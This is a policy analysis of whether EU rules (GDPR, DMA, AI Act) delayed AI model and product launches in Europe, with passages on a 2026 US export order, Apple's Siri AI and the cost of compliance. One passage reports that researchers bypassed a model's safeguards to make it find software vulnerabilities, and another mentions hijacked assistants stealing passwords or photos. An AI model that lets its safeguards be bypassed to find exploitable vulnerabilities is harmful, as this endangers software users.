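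The exclusion might not have exempted Meta from the Act's duties anyway. The Commission's guidelines require a clear EU exclusion, and Meta's terms fell short of this because they let Europeans use finished products built on the models. Meta wrote the terms before the guidelines appeared, so the shortfall is better evidence of whether similar clauses would work in future than of Meta's motives.

### What the comparison with the UK can show

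The UK kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. It has still had about 26 delays and non-releases, so European customers can wait for models even where no such law applies. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's video generator Sora was missing from the UK as well as the EU, though a commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's legal landscape for its absence.

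The EU had about 15 more cases than the UK. EU and UK data protection laws are so similar that their wording can explain little of this difference. GovAI's researchers attribute it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to EU regulators taking longer to clarify how the law applies to language models. Bard fits this explanation, since British users got it at the same time as Americans. Llama also fits, since Meta told Axios it planned to release its multimodal models in the UK, where it saw less uncertainty.

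*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in the UK, warns that companies may leave the British market if the UK imposes requirements they do not already meet. Companies have more to lose by staying out of the EU, which is a much larger market, yet they held back more models there than in the UK. This suggests that they expected more trouble or more work in the EU.

However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of one law. The EU also differs from the UK in having the AI Act, the DMA, many more languages and a separate data protection authority in every member state. Any of these could account for some of the 15 cases. The 15 cases may also reflect only a few decisions, because one decision can produce several cases, as when Meta excluded a whole family of models with one clause.

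Another reason the UK is an imperfect control group is that a company may plan one launch for the whole of Europe, so a problem with an EU regulator would delay the UK launch too. The difference between the two delays would then understate the effect of EU rules.

### How far the study clears the AI Act

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had delayed a model. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers in the future.

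The finding therefore applies to the period before the Act's penalties took effect, when leading developers could launch models without the required training summaries. Companies that now risk a fine may decide differently.

The study could also miss a delay that the Act caused everywhere. Suppose the US laboratory from the earlier examples spends three extra weeks on tests to satisfy the Code of Practice, then releases its model in San Francisco and Paris on the same day. A comparison with the US would show no European delay, even though customers in both places waited three extra weeks. Developers that prefer a single worldwide launch are likely to do this.

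Another weakness is that the stated causes of delays come from public sources. A company that lacks chips or has an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator, especially if it wants the law changed, which would make the 82% too high. A company delayed by regulation may say nothing, to avoid annoying a regulator it must deal with later, which would make the figure too low. Wrongly blaming regulators is probably more common among companies that campaign openly against EU rules, but the Bard case shows that some of the regulatory delays were real.

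The figures also cover only four companies, all of them large, American and able to pay for lawyers. They do not cover Mistral, xAI or the Chinese developers, some of which publish their models for anyone to download.

Press coverage overstated the findings. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that the study showed data protection rules "stalling AI adoption". The researchers measured when models became available, not how quickly businesses adopted them, which can be slow even when models are available immediately. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told her more narrowly that the GDPR had "sometimes" led companies to delay or withhold models, and that policymakers should weigh this drawback when they design rules.

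### The US export order of June 2026

Just after the period covered by GovAI's data, Europeans lost access to a leading model because of an American decision. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defence against cyberattacks.

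| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic presents an early version of Mythos and limits it to selected organisations |
| About 30 May | It tells the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may join the programme |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
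| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| By 10 September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

The US order covered foreigners inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The European Commission, by contrast, must normally give a company a chance to be heard before restricting its model.

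The US government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government.

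Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, but by GovAI's measure Europe had no delay, because Americans waited just as long. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept the model available to Americans alone. A future order might have that effect if developers build such checks in the meantime.

Mythos 5 returned to US organisations first, and ENISA started testing it up to 11 weeks after the first of them regained access. Reports differ on the length of the wait. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, counting from the first version in April. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gives three months, counting from the release to selected partners.

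The export order was only one reason for that wait. Anthropic had restricted Mythos from the start because of the risk of misuse, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of argument over what kind of access ENISA would get, and how much. The agency may use the model only for defence. According to Techzine's source, neither ENISA nor the UK's AI Security Institute received the newer version, 5.1. Since the UK has no AI Act, the Act is unlikely to explain why ENISA did not receive 5.1.

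EU officials hoped the Act would help them get access to Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in the spring that once the Commission's enforcement powers began, it would make sure it got access if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models.

Mythos is one of a growing number of models that developers supply only to organisations they trust. Other examples from early 2026 include OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, according to GovAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI also restricted the limited release of a new model to the US, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). It makes little sense to call such models late in Europe, because most ordinary customers cannot buy them anywhere. But being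 left out may matter more than a delayed chatbot to a European bank or power company that wants to find its own weaknesses before attackers do.

GovAI's researchers suggest that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. This is plausible for the most capable models, since one order cut off every European customer's access to a leading model overnight. But the judgement is based on very few events, and the government reversed the order within three weeks.

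American policy could also affect launch dates in less visible ways. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer consents (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days of testing as an example, which is about as long. If a developer does both at once and then launches late, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the American examination or the EU testing caused the delay.

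### Releases since June 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a month later, on 3 September, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). It gave businesses and security partners access first, and most paying ChatGPT subscribers had to wait. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a "messy" launch. European subscribers without access that week were therefore in the same position as many Americans.

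*OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), from the anonymous website The AI Downside, goes further and claims that the model had not reached Europe at all. It cites the lack of EU data residency at launch, meaning that OpenAI offered no option to keep customers' data in the EU. That can rule out a model for a hospital or a bank with strict rules on data storage, but it does not stop other customers from using it. BDM reported on 11 September that ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since published the EU training summary for the model, which it would not have to do for a model it kept off the EU market. The missing storage option could reflect data protection concerns, a shortage of European computing capacity or a rushed launch.

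Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also fall outside GovAI's dataset, which ends in May 2026, so the study cannot show whether the threat of fines has affected when such models reach Europe. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

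## Which laws have held back AI products and features?

Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, for keeping several AI features off European iPhones. GovAI's study of 375 model releases, though, found no strong evidence that the DMA had delayed any of the models. Meta cited data protection when it postponed its Meta AI assistant in 2024. Meta and OpenAI launched personal agents in the US in September 2026, and these reached most European consumers two to three months later. Neither company appears to have blamed a law for the delay. No company blamed the AI Act in any of these cases.

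### Apple's features and the DMA

The DMA binds "gatekeepers", companies that run services that many businesses have to use to reach customers. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS and iPadOS, the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that Article 6(7) requires Apple to let other companies use the same hardware and software features as its own services, free of charge. If Apple's assistant can read an email and book a table, a rival's assistant must be able to do so too, provided the user consents.

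Before a European launch, Apple therefore has to build both the feature and a safe way for competitors to use what the feature relies on. According to Apple's *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025), the Commission considers it illegal to release a feature without giving competitors that access. The fine for a breach can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

Apple first used this argument about AI in June 2024, when it said that legal uncertainty under the DMA would keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off EU iPhones that year. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this an open admission that Apple wanted to offer AI only where it did not have to allow competition. The features reached American iPhones on 28 October 2024 and European ones on 31 March 2025, 22 weeks later.

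The DMA explains only part of that wait. Apple Intelligence worked only in English until the March update, which added French, German, Italian and Spanish. German speakers in Switzerland, where the DMA does not apply, waited just as long for a German version.

Live Translation, which translates conversations through Apple's AirPods earphones, is a clearer case. It came out in the US in September 2025 and in the EU that December. Apple said its engineers needed the time to make sure opening the feature to other companies would not expose users' conversations. The three-month delay is consistent with that explanation. The DMA also affects features without AI. In September 2025 Apple was still withholding iPhone Mirroring, which shows the phone's screen on a Mac, a year after releasing it in the US.

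### The dispute over Siri AI

Siri AI, a new version of Apple's assistant that can carry out tasks in other apps, has caused the sharpest dispute. Apple presented it on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argues that the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any AI assistant "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", including messages, files and purchases. Attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords or photos. Apple had proposed giving rival assistants access to the same features as Siri AI through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

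The Commission rejected this plan. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the decision to withhold the product was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026). The Commission said Apple made no concrete proposal that complied with the law and asked only for an exemption of at least 18 months. An exemption could have let Apple win over iPhone users before other assistants had an equal chance.

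Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same 18-month plan. Apple considers it a solution because rivals would eventually get access, while the Commission considers it an exemption because rivals would not have access at the start. The Commission is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI. But Regnier also said that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU privacy and security standards. If so, Apple could not lawfully have launched in June, and the decision was therefore not entirely its own.

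The Mac offers an unusually good test of which law has kept Siri AI off European iPhones. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that the assistant is available on European Macs because the DMA's gatekeeper rules do not cover macOS. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally to both devices, so neither can be the cause. Without the DMA, Apple would almost certainly have launched on both.

The delay now also affects a new device. In October Apple presented HomeView, a tablet with a speaker that relies on Siri AI, and said it would not sell the device in the EU. *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026) noted that Apple also said it was working "constructively" with the EU, a milder tone than in June. On 8 December, Siri AI was still available in the EU only on Macs, according to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026). Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that day that the company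 wanted to offer it to everyone, but only in a way that protected privacy and security.

### Meta AI and the GDPR

The GDPR can delay a product at two points. The first is training. A company that trains a model on people's posts needs a legal basis, and most rely on "legitimate interests". Those companies must show that their purpose is legitimate, that they need the data to achieve it, and that people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. Until regulators agree on how this test applies to AI, a company can't be sure its model is lawful.

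The GDPR also applies to the product's own use of data. A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before risky processing. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to reply and can take another six. The regulator can pause this deadline while it waits for information. Companies rarely need this consultation, but it comes closer than most of the AI Act to making them wait for an official answer.

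A dispute over training data delayed the European launch of Meta AI, an assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Meta began offering it in the US in September 2023. In June 2024, after complaints from the privacy group noyb and a request from the Irish regulator, Meta paused its training on Europeans' posts. Meta said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for now because the product would be second-rate without local data. The regulator welcomed the pause in training, but it had not objected to the assistant itself.

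Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its US release. At first it offered only text chat, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data, which it had called necessary nine months earlier. The Irish regulator's request probably made the product worse for Europeans, but it did not make a launch impossible, and Meta chose to wait for a better product or clearer rules.

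The rules became clearer in December 2024, when the EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion that accepted legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for training AI models. Meta resumed its training plans in spring 2025, with a simpler objection form and other changes the Irish regulator had asked for.

### Muse and Dots

A personal agent is software that carries out tasks for its user, often through the user's accounts. Meta's agent, Muse, opened in the US on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI's, Dots, followed on 29 September. In mid-October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) listed both, along with Siri AI, as products that Europeans largely could not get, and cited the EU's rules on data protection, interoperability and AI. Less than eight weeks later, both agents were available in the EU.

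Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch of its Muse AI agent on 7 December, 90 days after the American launch. Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026) reports that British users had got Muse two weeks earlier. The UK has neither the AI Act nor the DMA, yet its users waited about 11 of the 13 weeks, so on the simplest reading EU law can account for only the last two.

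Data protection law is a plausible reason for the longer wait, because it applies in both places. An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads messages from friends, doctors and colleagues, who have not agreed to this. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes separate settings for what Muse may read in a connected account and whether Meta may train on the conversations. If the first American version lacked these controls, their addition would suggest that Meta spent part of the three months complying with privacy law.

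The DMA could explain some of the final two weeks. Article 5(2) forbids gatekeepers such as Meta from combining personal data from one of their main platforms with data from another service unless the user consents. Meta advertises that Muse can find clothes from a user's saved Instagram videos, which is the kind of combination the article covers. But two weeks is a normal gap between stages of a launch.

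OpenAI instead divided its customers by both plan and region. At launch, it offered Dots to Pro and Business Premium subscribers but excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and Switzerland. Business Premium customers had access everywhere, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). OpenAI ended the exclusion after nine weeks, on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

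This pattern makes the AI Act an unlikely cause. OpenAI was already supplying Dots to European businesses, so it already had to meet any duty that applied before the first supply in the EU. The DMA doesn't explain why Pro subscribers in the UK and Switzerland also had to wait, because it doesn't apply there. Data protection law is a more likely cause, because OpenAI has more responsibility under the GDPR for private subscribers' data than for business customers' data. A shortage of computing power is also possible, since leaving out a region is a simple way to limit demand.

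*OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026) reports that one part of Dots, making purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, is still available only to Americans. Canadians and Australians can't use it either, so European law is at most one of several reasons Europeans don't have it.

### What could the AI Act hold back?

The AI Act contains several duties that could delay a consumer product, even if no company has yet named one as the reason for a delay. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is simple to meet for a chatbot but harder for an agent. If an agent emails a landlord on its user's behalf, the landlord never chose to talk to software, and the provider might have to add a notice to every message. Providers of image and text generators must also mark the output in a machine-readable format.

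These are fairly small engineering tasks, and a company can do them once for the whole world. New abilities may take longer, because giving a systemic-risk model a browser and its own computer could require a new risk assessment under the Code of Practice.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, which could affect voice assistants. A product that infers from an employee's voice that she is angry or bored would be illegal in an office, except for medical or safety reasons. The provider could remove the function, or forbid such use and still sell to private customers.

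Some commentators suspected that this ban was why OpenAI left the EU out of the launch of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice, which responds to a speaker's tone. OpenAI began giving the feature to all paying subscribers in the US on 24 September 2024 and opened it to the EU four weeks later, on 22 October. It did not name a law as the reason for the delay. The ban is an unlikely explanation, because it took effect three months after the feature reached the EU, and OpenAI continued to offer the feature afterwards.

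### The cases by law cited

| Law the company cited | Product | US release | EU release | Most plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | Apple Intelligence on iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | The DMA and missing languages |
| DMA | Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Engineering work for the DMA |
| DMA | Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | By mid-October 2026 | Not by 8 December 2026 | The DMA and Apple's terms for opening its system |
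| GDPR in 2024; several, unnamed, in 2025 | Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | The dispute over training data and Meta's choice to wait |
| None stated | ChatGPT's Advanced Voice | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | Unclear |
| None stated | Muse | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | Data protection or a staged launch |
| None stated | Dots for Pro subscribers | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Data protection or limited computing power |
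| AI Act | None of these products | – | – | – |

Meta AI has two entries in the first column because Meta changed its explanation. The company initially singled out data protection, but when it launched Meta AI in 2025, it blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system".

The table covers only well-known products from three large American companies, so it cannot show how common such delays are. Markeviciute lists the AI Act among the laws that companies cite most often as reasons for late launches, but her article includes no example of a product that the Act held back.

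### Do the laws add up?

Markeviciute (2026) wrote in June that a growing number of technology companies were delaying or withholding features in the EU. One explanation is that the combined risk of delay under several laws makes a company hesitate even when no single rule forbids a launch. Suppose a new AI agent needs separate legal reviews under the GDPR, the DMA, the AI Act and consumer law, and each review has a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem that delays the launch. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

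Laws can also conflict with each other. The DMA requires Apple to give other companies access to data on the phone, while the GDPR requires companies to limit and protect such data. In theory, the user's consent resolves much of this conflict, but someone has to design a consent screen that satisfies both laws. The Commission and the EU's data protection authorities did not publish draft guidelines on applying the two laws together until October 2025, more than a year after Apple first cited the DMA as a reason for delaying AI features.

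The agents are weak evidence that these laws delay launches. British users waited almost as long as EU users for Muse and just as long for Dots, although fewer of these laws apply in Britain. But if the companies planned a single launch for all of Europe, EU laws could have delayed the British release too.

### Do companies use delays as pressure?

The other explanation is that companies blame regulation for their own business decisions, or withhold products to put pressure on lawmakers. Apple clearly had a motive, since it asked the Commission to repeal the DMA on 24 September 2025, the same day it told customers that the law was delaying their features (Apple, 2025). According to Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Apple had knowingly used the absence of Siri AI as leverage over Brussels, and that European iPhones would not get it until 2027.

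Apple also loses few sales by withholding a feature, at least at first. Most Europeans who want an iPhone will buy one without Siri AI, and the missing feature gives them a reason to complain to Brussels. OpenAI has less to gain from withholding Dots, because a customer who can't use it may not pay for a Pro subscription at all. Strategic withholding is therefore more plausible for a feature that comes free with a popular device than for a product sold separately. Apple's decision not to sell HomeView in the EU costs it more, because it loses every sale of the device there.

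Apple may have faced a real security problem and also seen a political advantage in publicising it, so a motive does not prove that the legal obstacle is invented. The two explanations lead to different predictions, though, and some of these can be checked.

Article 6(7) also applies to Android, and Google offers its Gemini assistant on European Android phones. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival assistants equal access, and in April it proposed measures. Such proceedings carry no fine. Google's example suggests that a gatekeeper can launch an assistant and settle the details of rivals' access later, which weakens Apple's claim that it had no choice. But Android was already more open, and Google had Gemini on phones before the Commission specified its demands. Apple would have been launching a new product after the Commission had rejected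 its plan.

Changes to the product can also help show whether a law delayed its launch. If a company spends months on compliance, the European version should include something new, such as access for rivals or an extra consent screen. If the product, the law and the law's interpretation are all unchanged, the company could probably have launched earlier. Swiss launch dates help too, because Switzerland shares languages with its EU neighbours but has neither the DMA nor the AI Act. If a feature is late in both Zurich and Munich, the cause is probably translation or the company's own schedule.

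Internal records would be the best evidence. A project plan from before June 2026 that set aside 18 months to build the Trusted System Agent would support Apple's account, while a memo on how long to hold out for an exemption would support Bloomberg's. The terms on which Siri AI eventually reaches European iPhones will also help. If Apple launches it in 2027 with full access for rivals, the company will have needed far less time than it asked for, which was 18 months after launch. If the Commission accepts a gradual rollout instead, a similar compromise might have been possible in 2026.

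## What do the duties cost, and do they keep smaller firms from launching?

No company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so nobody can measure what they cost or how many launches they prevent. The evidence consists of forecasts, surveys of firms' plans, and comparisons with other laws, mainly the EU's rules on medical devices. Most of the forecasts are based on one 2021 study, done when the Act was still a proposal.

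### Where the €29,000 figure comes from

Articles about the Act often say that compliance costs about €29,000 a year for each high-risk system. The figure comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners prepared for the European Commission. They estimated how much work each of five planned requirements would create for an average firm. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

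| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour | €10,977 |
| Extra staff, a fifth of a full-time post | €12,800 |
| Security testing | €5,000 |
| Additional data | €500 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The study assumes that a system costs €170,000 to develop and that the firm does none of the compliance work already. Under these assumptions, compliance adds about 17% to the development cost. Subtracting the work firms would do anyway by 2025 lowers the added cost to €18,629, or 11%.

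Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. If staff cost twice as much, the total rises to about €53,000. The study may also allow too few hours. The Dutch firm in the earlier examples needed 2,000 graded job applications for its final fairness test. At five minutes each, grading them would take 167 hours, nearly half the time the study allows for all five requirements.

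The European Commission used the same study to reach a much lower estimate. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body reviews it. The Commission left out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a competent firm makes sure its product works, and €7,764 for human oversight, because the customer pays for that. It then cut the remaining €10,780 by about a third to account for work that firms already do.

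An estimate of what a provider pays can reasonably leave out the customer's costs. The other omission is harder to defend, because without the Act a firm would still test whether its CV tool finds good applicants, but it might not test whether the tool finds them equally well among men and women.

### The quality system costs more

Neither figure includes the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk system needs. The CEPS study estimated this cost separately, mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. For a firm with 100 employees and no such system, setting one up and getting a first product through assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Upkeep would add €71,400 a year. Politicians still quote these figures, but the evidence for them is thin. Only 11 people answered a survey at the workshop, and six of them considered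 Cobbaert's estimates the most realistic.

The researchers also scaled the costs to smaller firms. They treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and let the other half grow with the number of employees:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × employees / 100

Suppose the Dutch firm has ten employees and one product, the CV tool. For a firm without an existing quality system, the lower estimates are €167,100 in fixed costs and €97,300 in variable costs. The firm would pay €167,100 + €97,300 × 0.1, or about €177,000, in its first year. The first row of the table applies the same formula to the other estimates.

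| First-year cost for ten employees and one product | No quality system yet | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| All items in the study | €177,000–252,000 | €136,000–167,000 |
| Without outside audits and reviews | €130,000–185,000 | €89,000–100,000 |
| Also without a full-time compliance employee | €68,000–123,000 | €27,000–38,000 |

The second row fits the Dutch firm better than the first because the Act lets the firm assess its own tool. The third row leaves out €62,400 for an employee who maintains the quality system. The study's text describes this work as normal business for a firm that already has a quality system, but its tables include the cost. A ten-person firm without such a system would still need someone to do the work, but probably not full-time.

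These totals exclude the work on the five requirements, which could add up to €29,277, though some of the documentation work overlaps. A firm starting from nothing could spend about as much on compliance as on developing its first product. A firm with an existing system might spend a third as much, and either would spend far less on compliance for a second product.

The duties cost small firms the most relative to their size. On the study's lower estimates, a firm without a quality system pays about €17,700 per employee if it has ten employees and €2,600 if it has 100. The size of this gap depends on the study's assumption that half the cost is fixed. But every firm has some fixed costs, since even a two-person firm has to read the law and write the procedures.

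The study calls a later launch a major cost but does not estimate it. If the Dutch firm expected to earn €20,000 a month from the tool, a four-month delay would postpone €80,000 of income while the firm kept paying its staff. For a start-up with little cash, this could matter more than a consultant's fee.

### The €31 billion dispute

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, put the cost to the EU economy far higher, at €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also said that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%, and that a small or mid-sized firm using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) says the total leaves out effects that are hard to quantify, such as founders leaving Europe.

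Two months later, the researchers whose figures Mueller had used called his result grossly exaggerated in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They said he had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored what companies already do. They also suspected that he had reached €400,000 by adding a year's upkeep of €71,400 to the highest set-up cost of €330,050.

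The tables in the CEPS study support the objection. One projection assumes that every AI system in the EU has to comply and that no firm has already done any of the work. With fast market growth, the costs in that projection total €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. If only 10% of systems are high-risk and firms get credit for existing practice, the total is €2.4 billion. Certification by outside bodies raises it to €4.4 billion, but most stand-alone systems don't need it.

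According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller had said before CEPS published its objection that his figure took account of quality management systems. This is true of the €400,000, but the €31.3 billion in the tables excludes the cost of those systems. Commission staff said they had excluded it because most companies making AI already had such systems, and that including it would be "misleading". Their argument is reasonable for a maker of medical scanners but doubtful for a ten-person software start-up, and the study expected small firms to be less likely to have such a system.

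Neither side's estimate is a good guide for a small firm. The €400,000 is for a company with 100 employees, no quality system and the highest costs throughout, while the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 is for one that has already done most of the compliance work. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson criticised both the Commission's analysis and the Center's, and called the Center a high-profile US lobbyist.

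### Newer estimates

The Commission produced another estimate in April 2026, according to an essay by Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank. 송 (2026) summarises the essay for a Korean news site in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. The Commission expected extra costs of €23,850 to €40,400 for some high-risk systems already covered by product-safety and quality rules. These include the cost of working out which duties apply and adapting existing quality procedures.

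That range is close to the €27,000 to €38,000 that the last row of the table above gives for a firm that has a quality system and needs no outside audit. The two estimates may not count the same items, but they suggest that a prepared firm would pay tens of thousands of euros rather than hundreds of thousands. The Commission's range is several times what it forecast in 2021.

Haak separately cites €29,300 a year per system and attributes it to a technology magazine. This is almost certainly the 2021 figure, rounded, so it adds no new evidence. The larger number was also still in use in March 2026, when Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, published an article headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

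Official estimates of the savings from simplification deserve the same caution. The European Commission's *Digital package* page predicts one-off savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this figure covers proposals on data and cybersecurity as well as AI. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the Commission's estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that some of the changes could increase legal uncertainty. Legal fees could cancel out a firm's savings on paperwork if it needs a lawyer to find out whether the relief applies.

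The GDPR shows how far off such forecasts can be. A 2013 study cited by CEPS forecast that data protection reform would cost an average small or mid-sized firm €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 18% said they had spent more than €50,000 on compliance. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a yearly average and the second describes the most expensive cases. Still, a start-up that budgets only for the average forecast risks underestimating its costs.

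### How many systems are high-risk?

The total cost depends heavily on how many systems the duties cover. The Commission assumed in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and CEPS used 10%, but neither had counted real systems.

In 2023, the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 AI systems used in business under a draft of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not decide about the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in its sample could therefore lie anywhere between 18% and 58%.

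CEPS's highest estimate of the cost of meeting the requirements across the EU in 2025 was €726 million, assuming that 10% of AI systems are high-risk. At 18% the cost would be about €1.3 billion, and at 58% about €4.2 billion. Classifying the doubtful cases differently would therefore change the total more than any likely error in hourly wages.

The sample was not random, so its 18% figure does not describe the whole market. Since then, legislators have added the exemption for systems that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work, and the AI Omnibus has narrowed the definition of a safety component. Both changes should reduce the number of high-risk systems. They may also have settled some of the doubtful cases, but a firm still has to judge, for example, whether its tool "materially" influences a decision.

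Uncertainty about whether a tool is high-risk is itself expensive for a small firm. If the Dutch firm wrongly decides that its tool is high-risk, it pays for work the Act doesn't require. If it wrongly decides that the tool isn't high-risk, an authority can later make it do all the required work at once, when the product is already on sale. Large companies can spread the cost of legal advice over many products.

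A better count will have to wait until at least December 2027, when providers of stand-alone systems must start using the EU database. Even then, the database will omit most systems built into products, as well as the older systems that are exempt.

### What firms say they will do

In 2022, appliedAI and several national AI associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the draft Act. Half expected it to slow AI innovation in Europe. A third thought their own systems would be high-risk, at least twice the share the Commission had assumed. About 18 firms (16%) were considering giving up AI development or moving it out of the EU.

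The survey measures firms' worry about the Act more than its effect on launches. The firms were reacting to a draft, start-ups that feared the Act had more reason to take part, and "considering" a move doesn't commit a firm to making one. The question also combined two very different decisions, since a firm that moves to London can still sell in the EU and avoids the duties only if it gives up its European customers.

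Some firms interviewed for the CEPS study said they might avoid building products that fall under the rules. A count of delayed launches would not include these products, because they would never exist. The Dutch firm, for example, might sell a tool for scheduling interviews instead of one that ranks applicants, and nobody outside the company would know it had planned the other.

The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies working on high-risk systems have trouble getting the information they need for compliance, particularly when they build on open-source models. The brief notes that legislators encourage their use. A small firm may choose an open-source model because it is free, then find that it has no supplier to ask about the training data. Even with the written agreement the Act now requires, a start-up has little power to make a large developer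 answer quickly.

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the costs could also deter spending on AI in the United States and weaken its lead over China. This seems unlikely for the largest developers, because even the highest estimate of compliance costs for one system is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. It is more plausible for a small American software company with only a few European customers. If those customers bring in €50,000 a year, leaving the EU may be cheaper than complying.

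### The medical device comparison

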